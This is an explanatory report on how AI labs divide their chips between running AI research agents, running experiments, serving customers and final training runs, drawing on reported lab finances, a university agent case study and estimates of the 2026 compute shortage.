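# How AI labs divide compute between running AI researchers and running experiments

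## Why do AI researchers and their experiments need the same chips?

Artificial intelligence (AI) labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use large stocks of specialised chips, called accelerators. The computing power of these chips, or "compute", is used to train new models, answer customers and test research ideas. By mid-2025 the leading labs were also using their best models to help build better ones, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reported on a workshop attended by lab staff. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

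An AI researcher here is a language model working as an agent that reads files, writes code, runs programs and acts on the results. Each running instance is called a copy, and many copies can share one set of weights, the numbers that training produces. Every copy needs chips to generate ideas and more chips to test them, so a lab with a fixed stock of chips has to choose between running more researchers and running more experiments.

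### What a lab does with its chips

Chips do two basic jobs in AI. Training adjusts a model's weights, and inference runs a trained model to produce output. A lab's actual uses are more varied, and Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, sorted them along roughly these lines:

- Product serving is inference for customers and other outside users. A subscriber asks a chatbot to summarise a contract, and the lab's chips generate the summary.
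- Researcher inference runs the AI systems that do or assist the lab's own AI research. A coding agent looking for a bug in a training script is an example.
- Experiments are test runs, trial trainings and ablations (runs that remove one component to see how much it mattered). Their purpose is to learn something. A team might train two small models that differ in a single layer and compare them.
- Data generation is inference whose output becomes training material. In Dean's illustration a model writes about sixteen tokens, or word fragments, for each one good enough to train on.
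- A final training run produces the version of a model that the lab releases or puts to use. Dean's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 allowed for one large run on 100,000 chips lasting four months.
- Monitoring is inference that checks what other models read and write. Dean assumed a monitor one-tenth as expensive as the model it watches, checking half of the traffic, which adds a twentieth to the cost of that traffic.

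R&D compute is all compute not used to serve products. Monitoring belongs partly to each category, since a lab monitors both its customers' traffic and its own agents. Labs keep the size of each use mostly private. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found no data on the share of research spending that goes to inference for running AI researchers.

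Labs own and rent several kinds of chip, so totals need a common unit. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing power of one H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) bases the conversion on each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic. Dean's figures, which use 16-bit arithmetic, put the H100 at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and the later B200 at 2.5 times that, so one B200 counts as 2.5 H100e. Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide.

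The unit fits training better than inference. A model generates text one token at a time, and the speed depends heavily on how fast a chip can move data out of memory. For this reason, Dean switched to memory bandwidth when counting AI researchers, and in November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index of inference performance that takes memory and communication between chips into account. "The same chips" is an approximation, since some hardware suits inference much better than training, and a lab may buy it for that job alone. The money and electricity could still have gone to chips for experiments, so the two uses compete earlier, when the lab places its orders.

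A lab can quickly move its existing chips from one use to another. In August 2026, OpenAI placed security restrictions on work with Astra, its most capable model at the time. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of the drop. Those chips moved from one kind of training to another, which is easier than moving them from training to inference. Still, OpenAI took the episode as a sign that researchers will find another use for any compute that is freed up.

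### One research task from start to finish

An agent's language model and the programs it launches normally run on different machines. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026), a plan for physicists, lists them as separate hardware needs. At University College Dublin, Safdar and Saadeldin put one agent in charge of designing an image classifier for about ten weeks (*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, 2026). The agent's model and its experiments took turns running, and the experiments ran on a shared computing cluster, where jobs from many users wait in a queue.

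Before the agent's ninth idea, its best design labelled 93.00% of a standard set of test images correctly. The ninth idea was a higher learning rate, which means larger adjustments to the weights at each training step. The table shows how that idea went through the loop, with times typical of the whole project.

| Step | Typical time | Chips that run the agent's model | Chips that run experiments |
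|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log and code, propose a change, edit the code | About a minute | Working for this agent | Working for other users |
| Submit the training job and stop | Seconds | Working for this agent | Working for other users |
| Wait in the queue | Highly variable | Free for other users | Working for other users |
| Train the modified classifier | Minutes to days, with a median of 2.5 hours | Free for other users | Working for this agent |
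| Read the result and record it | Seconds | Working for this agent | Free for the next job |
| Keep the change or undo it | Seconds | Working for this agent | Free for the next job |

Accuracy rose to 93.77%, so the agent kept the change. It next tried a weaker penalty on large weights, which lost 0.41 points, so it undid that change. Raising the learning rate again gained 0.19 points, but raising it once more lost 0.55. The agent found where the gains stopped by running each training. In the first phase of the project, it kept 15 of 42 changes. The *Blueprint* complains that scientific computing centres' usual rules for allocating machine time count most work of this type as "wasted compute", although the useful output is knowing how an experiment performed.

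Queueing and training took roughly 90% of the ten weeks. The agent generated no tokens during that time, because it was instructed to stop after each submission and a script restarted it when the job had finished. The experiments used about 2,400 GPU-hours (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of accelerator). These proportions come from a single agent that could run only one experiment at a time on a busy university cluster, and they would differ elsewhere. Fortune (2026) described a system that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built to speed up the training of a small language model. It ran 700 experiments in two days, about one every four minutes, and found 20 improvements. With runs that short, an agent has to come up with new ideas far more often per hour of experiment time.

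In Dublin, the university's cluster supplied only the chips for experiments, shown in the last column of the table. A lab that runs its own models draws on one stock of chips for both the models and the experiments. While an agent waits for an experiment, the chips that serve its model can serve other copies of the agent, or the lab can reassign them to experiments and shorten the queue.

### The difference from human researchers

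Human researchers don't need accelerators to think, so when a lab hired another scientist, it paid a salary and its stock of chips stayed the same. In principle the lab could have spent that salary on renting chips, but it could never trade freely between the two budgets, because the supply of chips grows only as fast as factories can package them and produce their memory.

The benchmark *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts at designing machine-learning experiments. Each participant described experiments to the same AI coder, which ran them on one H100 for up to 40 hours of GPU time. Tokens did not count against that budget, so a model could generate any number of them within 120 hours. Human attempts cost an average of $9,123, with salary at $119 an hour, compared with $282 for the best model.

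At the benchmark's price of $2.50 an hour, 40 hours on an H100 cost $100. If every attempt used its full allowance, experiments made up about 1% of the cost of a human attempt and a little over a third of the cost of an AI attempt. Most of the other $180 or so in an AI attempt paid for inference by the AI researcher, the coder and the monitors that policed the exchange between them. A lab's own inference costs may differ from these customer prices, and experiments at the frontier need far more than one chip. Still, in the benchmark, nearly all the money went to wages when a human was in charge and to chips when an AI was.

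AI researchers appeal to labs because of their low cost. Anthropic, which built a team of parallel AI researchers to work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), called scaling them "far easier and cheaper than scaling humans" and suggested that thousands of copies could in principle compress months of research into hours. But each copy also runs experiments, which need compute too. Human researchers whom Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 had already seen this problem. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* lists agents' heavy compute needs, "particularly if they run their own ML experiments", among the things that might hold automation back.

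### A lab with 100 chips

Suppose a lab has 100 identical chips and no customers. Each AI researcher runs on one chip, and each experiment uses four chips for a day. The researchers share the remaining chips equally for their experiments.

| AI researchers | Chips left for experiments | Experiments per day | Each researcher gets one experiment every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | About 25 | 1 hour |
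| 10 | 90 | 22.5 | 11 hours |
| 50 | 50 | 12.5 | 4 days |
| 90 | 10 | 2.5 | 36 days |

Ninety human researchers sharing all 100 chips would each get an experiment every 3.6 days. Ninety AI researchers wait ten times as long because they run on 90 of the chips themselves, which leaves only 10 for experiments. Each additional AI researcher also takes a larger share of the remaining experiment chips. The eleventh takes one of 90, and the ninety-first takes one of 10.

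The binding constraint is the input that would speed up research most if the lab had more of it, given its current mix. In a lab with one researcher, that input is probably researchers, since few could think up a worthwhile experiment every hour while also reading the results of the last one. In a lab with ninety, it is almost certainly experiments. An input's share of spending is a poor guide to whether it is the binding constraint, since the lab with ninety researchers spends 90% of its money on running them but is short of experiments.

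Real chips serve many copies of an AI researcher at once. This changes the numbers in the table a lot, but a lab still has to choose how to divide its compute between researchers and experiments. Dean's best guess for 2027 was that researcher inference would take about 6% of a leading lab's compute, because a larger share would provide plenty of research labour but leave too little compute for experiments. The researchers in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* also expected the time that experiments take to limit progress, even if AI labour became abundant. But they thought this labour could get much more out of each experiment by designing it better, running it at a smaller scale or stopping it early. If they are right, a lab could progress faster by running fewer experiments and putting more thought into each, up to a point. Finding that point requires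 a formal model of how well researchers and experiments can replace each other.

### Where the categories blur

AI workloads often mix training and inference, and reinforcement learning is the largest example. A model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the behaviour behind the successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and so is grading them when the grader is another language model. Toner and colleagues describe models grading solutions and filtering training data "at massive scale". A lab can therefore use much of the compute in a training run to generate text.

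According to the same report, a lab employee used internal AI tools to produce around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which a model practices tasks. That work was both researcher inference, because an AI system was assisting with research, and data generation, because the output was training material.

An agent's experiment may also call a model. Some tasks in *TasteVal* involve making a model robust against adversarial prompts, and a natural way to test such a model is to have it answer some. Jaffe and Sherburn counted all the time that the run's H100 was active as experiment time, whether the chip was training a model or scoring one.

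Training runs can also be experiments. Between July 20 and August 6, 2026, most of the compute that OpenAI gave to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models went to runs meant to test new safety and security measures. These runs count as training if a lab classifies compute by operation, but as experiments if it classifies compute by purpose, so two labs doing identical work could publish quite different shares of compute for experiments. Classifying by purpose is better for studying what limits research, but it requires a record of why each job ran.

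## How do labs divide their compute today?

Most published figures for how labs divide their compute are based on financial documents. The documents for OpenAI and for Anthropic in 2025 were leaked to journalists. Two smaller Chinese companies have filed accounts to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic did the same in October 2026. These documents allow a rough split between compute for R&D and compute for serving products. Epoch AI has also estimated the share of R&D compute that goes to final training runs.

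### OpenAI

In September 2024, OpenAI shared its finances with investors, and The Information and The New York Times reported them. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training compute that year and $1.8 billion on inference. It also listed $1 billion for research compute, amortised over "multiple years", so the 2024 figure included only part of the total cost. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI was spreading the cost over two years, and so estimated research compute at $2 billion. It then combined training and research, because outsiders do not know how OpenAI distinguishes them.

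The result is $5 billion for R&D compute and about $2 billion for inference, so R&D took nearly three-quarters of the total. The guess about amortisation hardly affects that share, which would have been 77% instead of 74% if OpenAI had spread the research bill over three years. A larger worry is that the documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024. As a check, Epoch AI compared the inference figure with OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and found that it implied a plausible profit margin of about 50% on inference.

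By 2025, a larger share of compute went to serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the 2025 split between R&D and inference at roughly even, again based on reported figures. OpenAI's cloud bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to press reports collected in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Half of the 2025 bill is about $8 billion, so OpenAI's spending on R&D compute grew by around 60% even though R&D's share of the total fell.

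### Anthropic and two smaller companies

The Information reported in December 2025 that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion on training models that year. Epoch AI treated this as the company's R&D compute and estimated inference spending from its gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying to deliver the product. Anthropic's reported margin was 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion, so delivery cost $2.7 billion. Epoch AI counted all of that as inference compute, but if some of it went to other things, such as customer support, then inference cost less.

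The two figures add up to $6.8 billion, which matches Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year. Epoch AI still calls its estimates for Anthropic "somewhat speculative" because they are based on second-hand reports of the company's finances.

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. The last column of the table gives R&D compute as a share of R&D and inference compute combined.

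| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Z.ai had little customer demand to serve. Its revenue in those six months was $27 million, and it spent almost seven times that on R&D compute.

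The gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's R&D shares depends partly on which chips are counted. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude, Anthropic's model, through their own clouds, and Anthropic pays for the chips involved. Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models in a similar way, but OpenAI did not pay for those chips. Epoch AI estimates that they amounted to at most a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Counting that many would lower OpenAI's R&D share for 2025 from about 50% to 40%. Leaving out the cloud companies' sales of Claude, which used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute, would raise Anthropic's share from 60% to about 67%. Anthropic's share is larger whether chips used for cloud companies' sales are counted for both labs or for neither.

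### How much goes to final training runs

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of the final training runs behind released models with total spending on R&D compute. The final runs accounted for 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

OpenAI's 9.6% comes to about $480 million, most of it for one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated the cost of training that model from the size of the cluster, using evidence that included satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric means of those ranges gives about $390 million, but the low ends give $130 million and the high ends give $1.2 billion.

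For most other models, the estimate starts from the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training required:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Denain and Wu assumed that the Chinese companies used H800s, Nvidia chips that peak at 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. At 25% utilisation, training a model that needs 10<sup>24</sup> operations on these chips takes 1.1 million chip-hours, which costs about $2.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu allowed utilisation to vary from 15% to 35% and the price from $1.50 to $3, so the same run could cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million.

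A lab pays for research some months before it releases the resulting model, so Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with models released one quarter later. Their total for MiniMax is $141 million over the four quarters to September 2025. The table lists $142 million for only the last three of those quarters, so one of the two periods is probably wrong.

### Why a frontier lab may need more experiments

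A frontier lab has to find out which ideas work. Suppose it tests twenty ideas at $10 million each, finds one that works, and uses it in a final run costing $50 million. The final run is then 20% of the lab's $250 million R&D compute spending. A competitor that learns which idea worked can test only that one and do the same final run, which would be 83% of its $60 million total.

Competitors can learn such things from publications and rumours, or by studying how a released model behaves. They can also train on its output. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of doing this by extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Sometimes just knowing that a result is possible helps competitors.

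If the catch-up explanation is right, companies behind the frontier should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, Denain and Wu put MiniMax's share at about 12%, close to the other two. That figure is too low, because the R&D total still includes research on Hailuo, but it shows how much one model family affects the comparison. Denain and Wu consider the evidence for the catch-up explanation inconclusive. They have stronger evidence that final runs took a minority of R&D compute spending at all three companies, whose budgets ranged from $141 million to $5 billion.

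### Anthropic's IPO filing

Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO) on October 26, 2026, and added third-quarter results a week later. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that compute is the company's largest operating expense. Sacra's analyst profile, *Anthropic*, cites the filing for "compute and infrastructure" expenses of $9.9 billion in the third quarter and $18.8 billion over the first nine months of 2026. The figure for the same nine months of 2025 was $4.4 billion. That fits the leaked total of $6.8 billion for all of 2025. It leaves $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter, which falls between the average of about $1.5 billion for the first three quarters and the $3.4 billion of early 2026.

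The compute expense was 56% of the $17.5 billion in operating expenses that *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported for that quarter. It includes the cost of serving customers and, as Sacra points out, spending beyond that, so it is neither a cost of revenue nor a measure of R&D. A conventional R&D expense would not isolate research compute either, since companies normally include researchers' salaries in it.

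An outsider needs to know what serving customers cost to estimate how much of the compute expense went to R&D. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion. At the 40% gross margin reported for 2025, serving would have cost $10.2 billion, more than the entire compute expense, so the margin has almost certainly risen. At a hypothetical 60% margin, serving would have cost $6.8 billion, leaving 31% of the compute expense for R&D. At 80%, it would have cost $3.4 billion, leaving 66%. These calculations treat the whole cost of delivery as compute, as Epoch AI did for 2025.

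Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) criticised Anthropic in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* for not reporting how many tokens its models process for customers or what each token costs. Multiplying these figures would give the cost of serving directly. They also noted that Anthropic does not say how much of its contracted capacity has arrived or is in use.

### What spending figures leave out

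Anthropic's compute costs rose 77% from the second quarter to the third, but the amount of computing it bought probably rose less. It spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts, according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If the short-term price were double, the half of the quarter's compute spending that went to short-term compute would have bought only a third of the chip-hours.

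Comparisons between labs also depend on whether compute is measured by spending or by power. Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, yet an OpenAI memo to investors estimated that by the end of the year Anthropic had about three-quarters as much data-centre power as OpenAI. Epoch AI suggests several reasons for the gap: Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, it relies more on Amazon's and Google's cheaper chips, and the two figures may follow different accounting rules. The memo might also be wrong, since it is one company's estimate of a rival's capacity.

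Accounting methods can also shift costs between periods. Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a cloud service and record the expense as capacity became available. It now leases more equipment directly, including $161 billion in five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that accountants treat such leases more like investments and spread the cost over time. They compare Anthropic to an airline leasing aircraft, because the company typically commits to capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and must pay for it even if some goes unused.

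Research also tends to use chips less fully than final training runs. Experiments fail, stop for debugging or can't start until others finish, while engineers work hard to keep a final run going. A final run's share of operations can therefore be well above its share of spending. If a final run took 10% of R&D compute spending at 35% utilisation, and everything else ran at 15%, the final run would perform about a fifth of all operations. Denain and Wu warn about this difference, and their percentages are shares of spending, not operations.

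The label "training" is also misleading. OpenAI's accounts for 2024 list $3 billion for training, about six times the estimated cost of the final runs behind its released models. Some of the rest may have gone to trial runs and some to models that OpenAI never released. Counting all $3 billion as the cost of producing new models would greatly understate spending on experiments.

None of these figures separates out researcher inference. When a coding agent works for an Anthropic researcher, the published totals do not show whether Anthropic counts its chip time as research or inference. This omission matters more as agents do more of the research. Anthropic said in its amended filing, quoted by Rijo, that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. OpenAI has released some data on its own agents, but separately from its accounts. Readers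 therefore cannot use any company's published accounts to check Dean's forecast that researcher inference would take about 6% of a leading lab's compute in 2027.

### Shares of a fast-growing total

OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate OpenAI's chips, assuming that those added each year matched the mix of models Nvidia was selling. Electrical power roughly tripled each year, but computing power roughly quadrupled because newer chips do more computing per watt. Computing power rose from 103,000 H100e to 386,000 and then to 1.74 million, a 17-fold increase in two years.

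A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending and typical rental prices gave 1.64 million H100 equivalents for the end of 2025, very close to the estimate based on power. For the end of 2024, it gave 506,000, about a third higher than the power-based estimate. Epoch AI preferred the power-based estimates because they required fewer assumptions.

Its estimates for the five leading labs at the end of 2025 are:

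| Lab | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI labs use, and outsiders have to guess how many go to advertising, recommendations or, in Google's case, cloud customers.

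Anthropic's compute grew nearly sixfold in 2025, from an estimated 209,000 H100e. This growth rate is less certain than OpenAI's because the starting figure comes from Anthropic's spending, while the final one comes mainly from an OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power capacity. Anthropic's annual cloud bill rose only 2.7-fold between 2024 and 2025, though a full-year bill lags behind a fleet growing this quickly.

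Both companies planned to keep expanding their compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure over the coming years, including $70 billion due within 12 months, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's compute expense would be about $39 billion a year.

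When a lab's compute grows this fast, R&D can get more chips even as its share falls. If OpenAI divided its year-end fleets the same way as its spending, R&D's chips would have tripled from about 285,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 870,000 a year later, even though its share fell from 74% to 50%.

Labs' compute may not keep growing so fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) considers a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the world's supply of chips, and a lab that gave customers a larger share would be more likely to leave its researchers with fewer chips than before.

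## What decides how much compute customers and new models take from research?

A lab gets the most from a fixed stock of chips by moving them to wherever one more chip is worth most. As a use gets more chips, each extra one is worth less, because the lab serves its best customers and tests its most promising ideas first. The lab should stop moving chips once the last one is worth the same in every use, which economists call equalising marginal values. Cunningham and colleagues use the same logic when they treat a lab's spending as evidence of what the lab believes its inputs are worth.

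Suppose a lab has 100 chips and uses some to serve customers and some for research, which here means running AI researchers and their experiments. The first chip that serves customers is worth $100,000 a year, the first research chip is worth $80,000, and the value of each additional chip falls steadily in both uses. The table shows what happens when the lab moves 20 chips from customers to research.

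| Use | Chips before | Value of the last chip | Chips after | Value of the last chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product serving | 70 | $30,000 | 50 | $50,000 |
| Final training runs | 20 | $50,000 | 20 | $50,000 |
| Research | 10 | $70,000 | 30 | $50,000 |

The 20 chips were worth an average of $40,000 each with customers and $60,000 each in research, so moving them to research gains the lab $400,000 a year. Customers still have more chips than research does, and their average chip is worth more ($75,000 against $65,000). Neither fact is a reason to move chips back, since only the value of the last chip in each use matters.

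Now suppose demand rises and each serving chip is worth $25,000 more. The best division of the 100 chips becomes 65 for customers, 15 for training and 20 for research, so the lab moves ten chips from research and five from training to customers. But if the lab can rent extra chips for $50,000 a year, it does better to rent 25 for customers and leave research and training with all the chips they had. Customers take compute from research mainly when a lab can't get more chips at a price it is willing to pay.

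### Why the values are hard to know

Many customers pay a flat monthly fee, so a lab can only estimate the value of the compute used to serve them. Someone who uses a chatbot ten times as heavily costs the lab roughly ten times as much but pays nothing extra, as the compute researcher Lennart Heim explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Extra compute for these subscribers brings in no extra revenue that month, but it may keep them from leaving, and their fees next year would help pay for that year's chips.

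Training a new frontier model improves both the copies that answer customers and the copies that do research. The value of the training run depends on how much better the model turns out to be, how many chips will run it and how soon a better model replaces it, none of which the lab knows when it commits chips to the run.

Research is even harder to value because most ideas fail, a good one may take many months to reach a released model, and competitors may learn it for free.

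Rental prices give a lab a firm figure for what it could earn by letting someone else use its chips. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, makes more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). Elon Musk has sidelined some of the company's own AI projects and warned engineers that wasting GPUs could get them fired. In late November 2026, SpaceX was asking $10 to $12 an hour for recent Nvidia chips in small clusters (Parekh, 2026, *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*). At $11 an hour, an experiment that occupies 1,000 chips for a week costs SpaceX about $1.8 million in lost rent. A manager may not be able to say whether the experiment is worth that much, but can use the lost rent as the minimum it should be worth.

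### The compute shortage of 2026

In late March 2026, heavy users of Claude began reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic had made usage at peak times count more toward those limits, and it stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began shutting down Sora, its video generator, while weekly users of Codex, its coding agent, rose to four million developers. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google limited Meta's use of its Gemini models in June because demand exceeded capacity, and that Meta told its staff to conserve tokens.

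The squeeze continued into the summer. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), published in July, describes demand for models as growing faster than capacity. The AI Downside's *‘Brought to You in 5-Hour Increments’* (2026), a collection of user complaints, records that OpenAI brought back a five-hour cap in late August, a few weeks or months after dropping it. Labs can have other reasons for a cap, such as stopping a few subscribers from costing far more than they pay, so no single cap proves a shortage.

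Heim thought labs preferred rationing to raising prices because rationing lets everyone keep using the product. Labs also limit the quality of what they serve. ChatGPT's automatic mode sends easy questions to a cheaper model, and Anthropic made one of its smaller models the default. In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) argued that labs could probably make their deployed models more capable by using more compute for inference, but that the cost kept such versions off the market.

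Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) tried to measure the gap between supply and demand. It modelled how fast the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of all AI computing power, could run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. The chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second if requests were short, but only 500 million if each request included 128,000 tokens of text to read. Capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that Google and other providers processed was growing about tenfold.

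Epoch AI also estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Apple or employees at Meta, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. For the long requests that coding agents make, that demand could exceed what all the modelled chips can supply.

The tenfold figure is weaker evidence of a shortage than it seems, because it counts the requests that providers served, not the ones they turned away. Providers must have found the capacity to serve them, perhaps by using smaller models, serving more efficiently or taking chips from other work. Epoch AI warns that nobody outside knows how large the models behind these tokens were. Supply for agents also grew faster than the May estimate. In November, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put a year's growth in the capacity to run agents at 4.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for computing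 power.

By the end of 2026, the shortage had eased for some buyers. Large labs and cloud companies had spent most of the year reserving nearly all new chips in contracts of up to five years, which left little for anyone else to rent. In November, rental contracts for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips became 10% cheaper, the first monthly fall on record for most of them, according to data from the research firm SemiAnalysis in the Chinese financial news report *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (华尔街见闻, 2026). SemiAnalysis attributed the fall to new supply due in 2027 and saw no weakening of demand.

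By December the remaining shortage was probably of large, fast, modern clusters rather than of compute in general. Parekh reports that Anthropic chose not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, although it had been paying extra for short-term compute that autumn. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that brokers had the impression some developers had rented too much.

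### Serving fewer customers

As AI researchers improve, an additional chip becomes worth more in research, so a lab with a fixed stock should move chips from customers to research until an additional chip is worth the same in both uses again. The customers who bring in the least money should lose service first. Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 cuts to video generation and to outside tools running on flat-rate plans fit that order. But the freed chips may have gone to better-paying customers, and neither company has published figures showing that chips moved from customers to research.

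A lab could cut the compute it gives customers much further if it expected AI researchers to speed up its progress several times over, because a month's lead in research might then be worth more than a year's subscriptions. It might keep its best model for internal use and serve the public with one that needs less compute, or stop taking new customers.

The usual argument for giving compute to customers is that they pay for the chips. At a hypothetical gross margin of 60%, each dollar of serving compute brings in $2.50, or $1.50 more than it costs. A lab that moves that dollar's worth of chips to research gets a dollar of research compute now but gives up $2.50 that it could have spent on compute later. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback loop in their model of AI progress, where better AI models earn more revenue, the revenue buys chips, and the chips help to make better AI models.

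They also point out that money raised on investors' expectations covers more of a lab's budget than current revenue does. This could favour either research or customers. Investors who believed in an internal research programme could pay for it while revenue fell, but many investors judge a lab by how fast its revenue is growing and might take a fall as a sign of trouble.

The reply is weakest when a lab has money but can't get chips. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier labs' compute. If so, more revenue may not buy any additional chips until new capacity arrives, perhaps a year or more later. At a 60% margin and constant chip prices, a chip-month spent serving customers pays for 2.5 chip-months of research after the wait, so a chip-month of research today has to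 be worth more than that, and more still if chips get cheaper. That threshold is high for chips serving the average customer, but much lower for chips serving a heavy user on a flat-rate plan, who may bring in less than the chips cost.

So a lab has good reason to trim its least profitable service well before it has reason to give up its main business. It would cut much more than that only if it expected very rapid gains from research or had investors willing to replace the lost revenue.

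### Better copies or more copies

Chips can also give a lab more AI research labour in two different ways. The lab can run more copies of its present model, or it can train a better model and run the same number of copies. Cunningham and colleagues represent the choice with a simple formula:

effective AI labour = C<sup>γ</sup> × K

K is the compute that runs the AI researchers, C is the capability of the model, and γ (gamma) sets how much capability counts compared with quantity. C is calculated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Each additional point on the index multiplies C by *e* (about 2.7). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so its C is about 2.7 times as high.

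The elasticity of capability, C, to training compute is about 6.5, so 1% more training compute raises C by about 6.5%. Doubling training compute multiplies C by 2<sup>6.5</sup>, or about 90, which is equivalent to 4.5 points on the index. Effective labour scales as C<sup>γ</sup>. Because γ is only about 0.15 to 0.3, the doubling raises effective labour by a factor of between 2<sup>6.5 × 0.15</sup>, or 1.97, and 2<sup>6.5 × 0.3</sup>, or 3.86. This is roughly the same effect as running two to four times as many copies.

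Strictly, it is worth two to four times as much compute for running copies. A larger model uses more compute per token, so the same chips may run fewer copies of it.

The range comes from Villalobos and Atkinson, who studied several ways to get the same performance with less training and more inference. In repeated sampling, for example, a model produces many answers and a filter picks the best. They found that this could cut training compute to a tenth if inference compute rose about 32-fold. As a rule of thumb for language models and other systems, cutting training compute tenfold requires 10 to 100 times as much inference compute.

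The two values of γ, 0.15 and 0.3, come from dividing one and two by 6.5. The calculation above multiplies them by 6.5 again, which restores the original range and cancels out the capability index. The estimate of two to four times as many copies therefore restates the 2023 rule of thumb. Any mistake in that rule would carry over directly into the estimate, while a mistake in the 6.5 would have little effect.

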